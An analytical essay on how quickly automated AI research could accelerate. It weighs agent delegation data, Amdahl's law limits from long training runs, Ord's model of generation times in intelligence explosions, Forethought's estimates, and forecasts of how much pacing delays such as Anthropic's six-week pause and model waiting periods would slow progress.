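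Success also fell more slowly with length than it would if agents had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. In that case, doubling a task's length would reduce the success rate from 46% to 21% (0.46²), but the actual rate was 35%. Researchers may be choosing long tasks that suit agents especially well.

Vague goals explain the results of the CRUX group's experiment (Kirgis and colleagues) better than task length does. The engineering also took many hours, but the agents could tell when the code ran, while they had no comparable way to tell when they had answered the research question.

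Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of work in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. Users came from every major occupation, and most ordinary code is quick to test, so people seem to keep doing the planning even when feedback is fast. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject, perhaps because they could state their goals more precisely.

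Vague goals and long delays are hard to separate, though, because a vague goal can cause a long delay. If nobody can say in advance what would count as success, researchers can't trust any early test and have to wait for expert reviewers or for other teams to adopt the idea. The steps with the longest delays would then be hard to automate even if every experiment finished instantly.

Unfamiliar internal code is a more natural explanation for the low success rate on serving code. A company's serving software is usually private, so a model's training data may include little about it. In the CRUX experiment, the agents could choose their own tools and write their own code. But OpenAI's agents are reportedly excellent at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, which is also internal. A repair often starts from an error message and ends when the error is gone, while new serving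 code has to work with many other parts of the system without breaking them. Unfamiliar code may therefore matter most when the agent has no clear test.

The hardest explanation to rule out for the higher success rate is that researchers changed which tasks they delegate. If agents always succeeded at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, raising the easy share of delegated tasks from 19% to 51% would raise their overall success rate from 23% to 46%, even though the agents had not improved. This is the same increase OpenAI reported. Task selection could also hide some of the agents' improvement, because OpenAI says researchers are delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

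Researchers' choices about what to delegate could also make it look as though the steps that are quickest to check are automated first. Agents will look good at slow, important decisions if researchers hand them over only when the answer seems obvious, and no one can measure a success rate if researchers never hand them over. A company could avoid this problem by giving agents a random sample of its research tasks, including some that researchers would rather keep, and recording how long each result took to arrive.

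## How much do the slowest steps hold back a cycle of self-improvement?

Suppose a company takes 20 weeks to develop each new model, with 8 weeks of coding and small experiments followed by 12 weeks of large training runs. If agents make the first part ten times as fast, it shrinks to 0.8 weeks, but the training runs still take 12. The whole cycle then takes 12.8 weeks, so it is only 1.56 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, which also limits how much a faster kernel can shorten a training run. Even unlimited speed in the first part would help only slightly more:

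| Speed-up of coding and small experiments | Length of the cycle | Speed-up of the whole cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 weeks | 1× |
| 2× | 16 weeks | 1.25× |
| 10× | 12.8 weeks | 1.56× |
| 100× | 12.1 weeks | 1.66× |
| Unlimited | 12 weeks | 1.67× |

Faster agents also make it more valuable to shorten the training runs. Halving their length would shorten the original cycle by 30% and the 12.8-week cycle by 47%.

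A speed-up of 1.56 makes a large difference over a year because the gains from each cycle compound. If each cycle doubled the efficiency of the company's models, efficiency would grow about 6-fold a year with 20-week cycles and about 17-fold with 12.8-week cycles. Amdahl's law also covers only the length of a cycle, and faster work could increase how much each cycle achieves. The company could instead keep spending 8 weeks on the first part and test ten times as many ideas, which might produce a much better model in the same 20 weeks.

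### Growth in steps

Many forecasts of recursive self-improvement use a continuous formula such as

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A measures how capable or efficient AI systems are, k sets the pace, and p describes how strongly A affects its own growth. If p = 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite time. For example, with p = 2 and both k and A starting at 1, A reaches 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinity at time 1. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite capability, but the formula could still be accurate for a large part of the rise.

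The formula assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, developers have to finish a better system before it can contribute. Ord therefore counts passes around the feedback loop:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n),

where A_n is the level after n passes and f is the improvement from the next pass. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the next five values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is extremely fast growth, but A is finite after any number of passes. If every pass takes six months, A can't become infinite by any particular date, however fast f grows.

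Ord then lets the passes differ in length. If the nth pass has generation time T_n, it ends at time T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n. He proves that A becomes infinite in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many passes.
- The improvements add up to more than any limit.

If the generation times have a finite total and the improvements don't, infinitely many passes fit into a finite time and A grows past every level. If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of passes fit before any date, and A is still finite after each one. If the improvements have a finite total, A can't exceed a fixed level however many passes there are.

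Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, each pass multiplies A by 2^A, and the generation time falls as 1/n. Growth is never singular, because the generation times add up in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite total. In the second, each pass adds only 1/n to A, but growth is singular because the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, which gives a finite total.

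Growth that reaches infinity in finite time can still be slow. If the first pass takes a year and A starts at 1, the first loop brings A to 2,048 in less than two years. The second loop gains only about 10 in nine and a half years and takes about 100 years to reach infinity. For anyone preparing for rapid progress, how long each pass takes matters more than whether the total time is finite.

Doubling time can't replace generation time in this analysis. If the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42 and so on, with six months per pass, the average doubling time falls from six months in the first pass to about 17 days in the fifth. Someone who tracked only doubling times might conclude that growth was heading for infinity, although the generation time stayed at six months.

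### Solomonoff's example with a six-month floor

Ord illustrates singular growth with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Solomonoff imagined that AI systems took over designing faster computers and ran on the computers they designed. If the first doubling took two years, the AI systems would then work twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. All the doublings together would take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, by which time the computers would be infinitely fast.

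Now suppose that no doubling can take less than six months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip:

| Doubling | Time it takes without a floor | Finished after | Time it takes with a floor | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
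| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 years | 6 months | 4 years |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 4 years, less 1.4 days | 6 months | 7 years |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 4 years, less 2 minutes | 6 months | 12 years |

The two versions are identical for the first three and a half years, so no one could tell them apart from early measurements. The floor rules out infinite speed, but after ten years computers would still be 65,536 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times if AI systems had never sped up the work.

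### What happens when generation time stops falling

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print the finest details on chips takes decades, designing better pretraining takes months, and improving a scaffold (the code that gives a model its tools and instructions) can take seconds. AI systems could shorten each of these loops, but each probably has a minimum length.

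Once a loop reaches its minimum, growth depends on what each pass adds. A fixed amount gives linear growth, and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. Ord finds the second quite plausible and describes how an intelligence explosion might then proceed:

1. People do the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace.
2. AI systems do more of it, generation time falls, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
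3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again, but at a much faster pace.
4. The remaining room for improvement runs out, and progress levels off.

The 20-week cycle could pass through the second phase quickly. If each new model halved the time for coding and small experiments, successive cycles would take 20, 16, 14 and 13 weeks. These four cycles would take a little over a year, and the next could be at most one week shorter.

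This assumes that the large runs always take 12 weeks. Ord discusses Eth and Davidson's proposal that each AI system could make training the next one faster. That would reduce the minimum time, though Ord expects the reductions to reach a limit too. The 12 weeks are also partly a choice, because developers have mostly used faster hardware to train larger models. A company in a hurry could shorten its runs instead.

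### Overlapping cycles

A company can start training a model before it finishes the previous one. If it starts a 12-week run every 4 weeks, it finishes a model every 4 weeks, with three runs sharing its hardware at a time. The generation time is still at least 12 weeks, even though the release dates would suggest 4, because a model can contribute only to runs that start after it is finished, and each of those takes 12 weeks.

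Ord suggests a formula that fits this case, in which the growth of A depends on its level some time earlier. The simplest version is

dA/dt = kA(t − T),

where T is the delay. A fixed delay rules out singular growth here as well, even if f(A) grows much faster than A. The next table shows how much a 12-week delay slows this simplest version:

| Doubling time without a delay | Doubling time with a 12-week delay |
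|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 1 week | 5 weeks |

When cycles overlap, the delay has little effect while progress is slow and a larger one as agents speed it up. Between the first and last rows, research becomes 52 times as fast, but actual growth becomes only about 12 times as fast.

### More improvements in each run, or smaller runs

Fast researchers can also collect more improvements during a run and use them all in the next one. In Ord's model, each pass then takes just as long but adds more. If the gain per pass keeps growing, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, progress can keep accelerating even if each pass takes at least 12 weeks. Improvements also accumulate when someone delays a run, which *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls an algorithmic overhang.

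The strongest reason to think that long runs won't prevent rapid progress is that a team can test many changes in one run, but this depends on small experiments. A team that puts 50 changes into one large run has to know in advance that they will work in a larger model and won't interfere with one another. If the model turns out badly, the team also has to find out which change was responsible, and some faults don't show up in short tests.

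Companies could instead train smaller models more often. On the same hardware, a run with a tenth of the computation takes 1.2 weeks rather than 12. Coding and small experiments take another 0.8 weeks, so the whole cycle takes 2 weeks. If each cycle doubled efficiency, four cycles would make models 16 times as efficient in eight weeks, more than making up for the tenfold cut in computation.

The small models would have to be good enough to help with the next round of research, and each cycle would have to yield as much as a cycle with a large model. If the company later went back to large models, the gains would also have to carry over to them.

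### Improving a model without new pretraining

Some improvements don't require a new pretraining run. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he names progress outside pretraining as one of the proposal's weaknesses.

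Post-training can be much quicker than pretraining. It took about two weeks for the largest K2-Horizon model. If post-training kept producing large gains, a company might complete several generations during one pretraining run.

Ord replies that the fastest loops cover only a tiny part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they soon run out of improvements. Suppose an agent rewrites its own scaffold every hour. If the first rewrite adds 10 points to its score, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The agent could do a thousand rewrites in six weeks, but the last 990 would add almost nothing. Under Ord's theorem, such a loop fails because its improvements have a finite total. Pretraining may have much more room for improvement, but its generation time can't shrink toward zero.

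The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 suggests that post-training can account for far more than a tiny part of a model's improvement. But OpenAI released the two models about 11 months apart, so the improvement wasn't quick even without a new pretraining run. It also came largely from a new kind of training, and repeating that training on the same base model may not bring another gain as large.

A new pretrained model can also allow further improvements to scaffolds and post-training. These fast loops would then add to each generation's gain, but the long-run pace would still depend on how often a new pretrained model arrived.

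### Will automated research accelerate?

Forethought, a research organization, considers a related question in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). Its analysis centers on r, the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of effort takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, it doesn't. Forethought considers three feedback loops and ignores obstacles such as regulation:

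| What AI systems improve | Estimate of r | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

The estimate of r for software is very uncertain. Forethought cites one analysis that gives 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and another that gives a range of 0.5 to 2 after accounting for limited computing power for experiments. Forethought also expects r to fall below 1 eventually, as improvements become harder to find.

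This analysis has no minimum time per cycle. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first took a year and r never changed, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. The 12th doubling would be the first to take less than 12 weeks. By the time it began, six years would have passed and research effort would have grown about 2,000-fold. In this example, leaving out a 12-week training run makes little difference for most of the period. With a higher r or a faster start, the omission would matter much sooner.

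In Forethought's analysis, the two chip loops are the most likely to sustain acceleration, but they also have some of the longest delays because companies have to design chips and build factories. So a loop can be very likely to accelerate and still be slow at first.

### Researchers who think 30 times faster

In March 2024, Forethought's interviewers ased five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labor, but computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. The researchers estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, according to *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

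Most of them thought the running time of experiments would be the main limit. A 12-week run would feel like almost seven years to a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast.

Amdahl's law shows how much the estimates differ. If part of the work became 30 times as fast and the rest stayed at its original speed, a twofold overall speed-up would mean that the rest had taken about 48% of the original time. A 20-fold speed-up would mean that it had taken less than 2%, which is plausible only if the AI researchers can avoid most of the slow experiments or learn much more from each one.

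The researchers suggested that AI systems could remove subtle bugs, monitor every run and stop the hopeless ones early. The systems could also run many more small experiments, which often take longer to code than to run. Large experiments would gain less from better code, because teams usually find most bugs in smaller runs first.

Researchers disagreed about how much better than people AI systems could be at choosing experiments. One thought that many people were already very good at this and that noise in the results limited any further gain. Another thought that a few experiments were worth far more than the rest, so AI systems might make a large difference by choosing more of the best ones.

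The sample was only five people, whom the interviewers found through their own contacts. The interviews also took place before the first reasoning models, which showed how much reinforcement learning could improve a model after pretraining.

### Is a shortage of time the same as a shortage of researchers?

One thought experiment supports higher estimates by imagining the opposite of automation. Three companies have the same total amount of computation, equal to one H100 GPU running for 10 million years:

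| Company | Researchers | Time | H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 800 | 1 week | 500 million |
| Normal | 4,000 | 1 year | 10 million |
| Automated | 200,000, as good as the best 100 in the world | 50 years | 200,000 |

The automated company's 50 years represent one year in which its researchers think 50 times as fast. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one, even with the same computation. If having less time and fewer researchers reduces progress that much, having more of both should increase it a lot.

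But the slow company also can't finish an ordinary pretraining run in a week. Adding GPUs doesn't solve this, because GPUs have to exchange data, so a run on ten times as many usually isn't ten times as fast. The slow company might therefore fail because of the wait rather than a shortage of researchers.

Defenders of the thought experiment answer that we should imagine the slow company's GPUs as 50 times faster, so that a run takes up the same share of its time as in the normal company. This makes the comparison fairer but removes the delay from it. The thought experiment can then suggest how much more researchers could get out of a fixed amount of computation, but not how much they would be held back by a 12-week run, which would feel like eleven and a half years in an actual automated company.

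Another objection is that today's research methods suit today's mix of people and hardware. A company that had always had few researchers and enormous numbers of GPUs would have automated its hyperparameter sweeps and developed ways to train models in a day. It would do better than a normal company that suddenly lost most of its staff, so we may overestimate the value of labor when we imagine the slow company.

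The hardest disagreement to settle is about large experiments. Optimists point out that the computation available for AI research has grown about ten-million-fold since 2012, and extra researchers have remained useful throughout. Skeptics reply that experiments have grown too, so the number that can be run near the largest scale may hardly have changed. If progress depends on that number, there could soon be too little useful work for 900 times as much labor.

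Companies could respond by working with smaller models, but some methods may have no effect there. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences, may not improve GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. But the Transformer and mixture-of-experts both began in much smaller models and still work in today's larger ones. The skeptics' argument is therefore strongest for new abilities that only large models have, and weaker for changes that make training more efficient.

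### What does a six-week delay cost?

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to produce a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true effect would be slightly larger.

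The most important assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Existing models still write code and run experiments, and the company can use the results in the later run. Losing 2 to 3 days out of 42 is the same as doing research at 93% to 95% of normal speed for six weeks. If all research had to wait for the new model, the loss could be the full six weeks.

The estimate also covers only one late start. It doesn't show what would happen if every pretraining run took six weeks longer, because that delay would recur with each generation.

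Forecasts for waiting periods come closer to this case. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made a rough estimate for a different policy, a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research:

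| Policy | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research (Lifland), 37 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days for superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year for the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

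A repeated wait can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to every new model, but the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14-day wait as far too short and considers a case with six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is smaller because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

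In Ord's terms, if each new model has to help build the next, a 60-day wait means that each cycle takes at least 60 days. The wait doesn't affect a loop in which an existing model improves its own scaffold.

If these forecasts are right, the total amount of experimentation matters much more than the date of one large run. But they all depend on assumptions about how good AI systems will become at choosing experiments. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes the AI Futures model as using a fixed projection in which computing power grows about 180% a year, along with a rapid improvement in research taste.

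He built a version that separates two kinds of taste. The first is the ability to find small-scale gains that carry over to large models, which AI systems can practice because the measurements eventually arrive. The second is the ability to tell whether those measurements reflect real value, which is harder to check. When both improved at the rate in the AI Futures model, AI could outperform top experts at nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. When the second improved at a sixth of that rate, the date moved 20 months, to February 2029. Anthropic's delay moved the forecast by 2 to 3 days.

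### Should companies report their generation times?

Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the model's answers. Release dates aren't enough to work out these times when a company's runs overlap.

Companies would need a common definition of generation time to make their reports comparable. They could, for example, measure it from the day a model starts helping with research to the day a successor that uses its contributions starts helping too. They would also have to report pretraining and post-training separately, since an average over many quick loops could obscure a slow one. The reports would be more useful if they included how much each generation improved, because a company can accelerate even if its generation time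 stays constant.

Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will or won't become singular. Suppose two companies both report that their generation time has fallen from 20 weeks to 16. At the first, only coding gets faster, and the time it takes halves with each generation, so the next two generations take 14 and 13 weeks. At the second, the whole cycle gets 20% shorter each time, so the next two generations take about 13 and 10 weeks. If the second pattern continued forever, all the generations would take 100 weeks in total. But a company whose cycle can't go below 5 weeks would report the same first four generation times.
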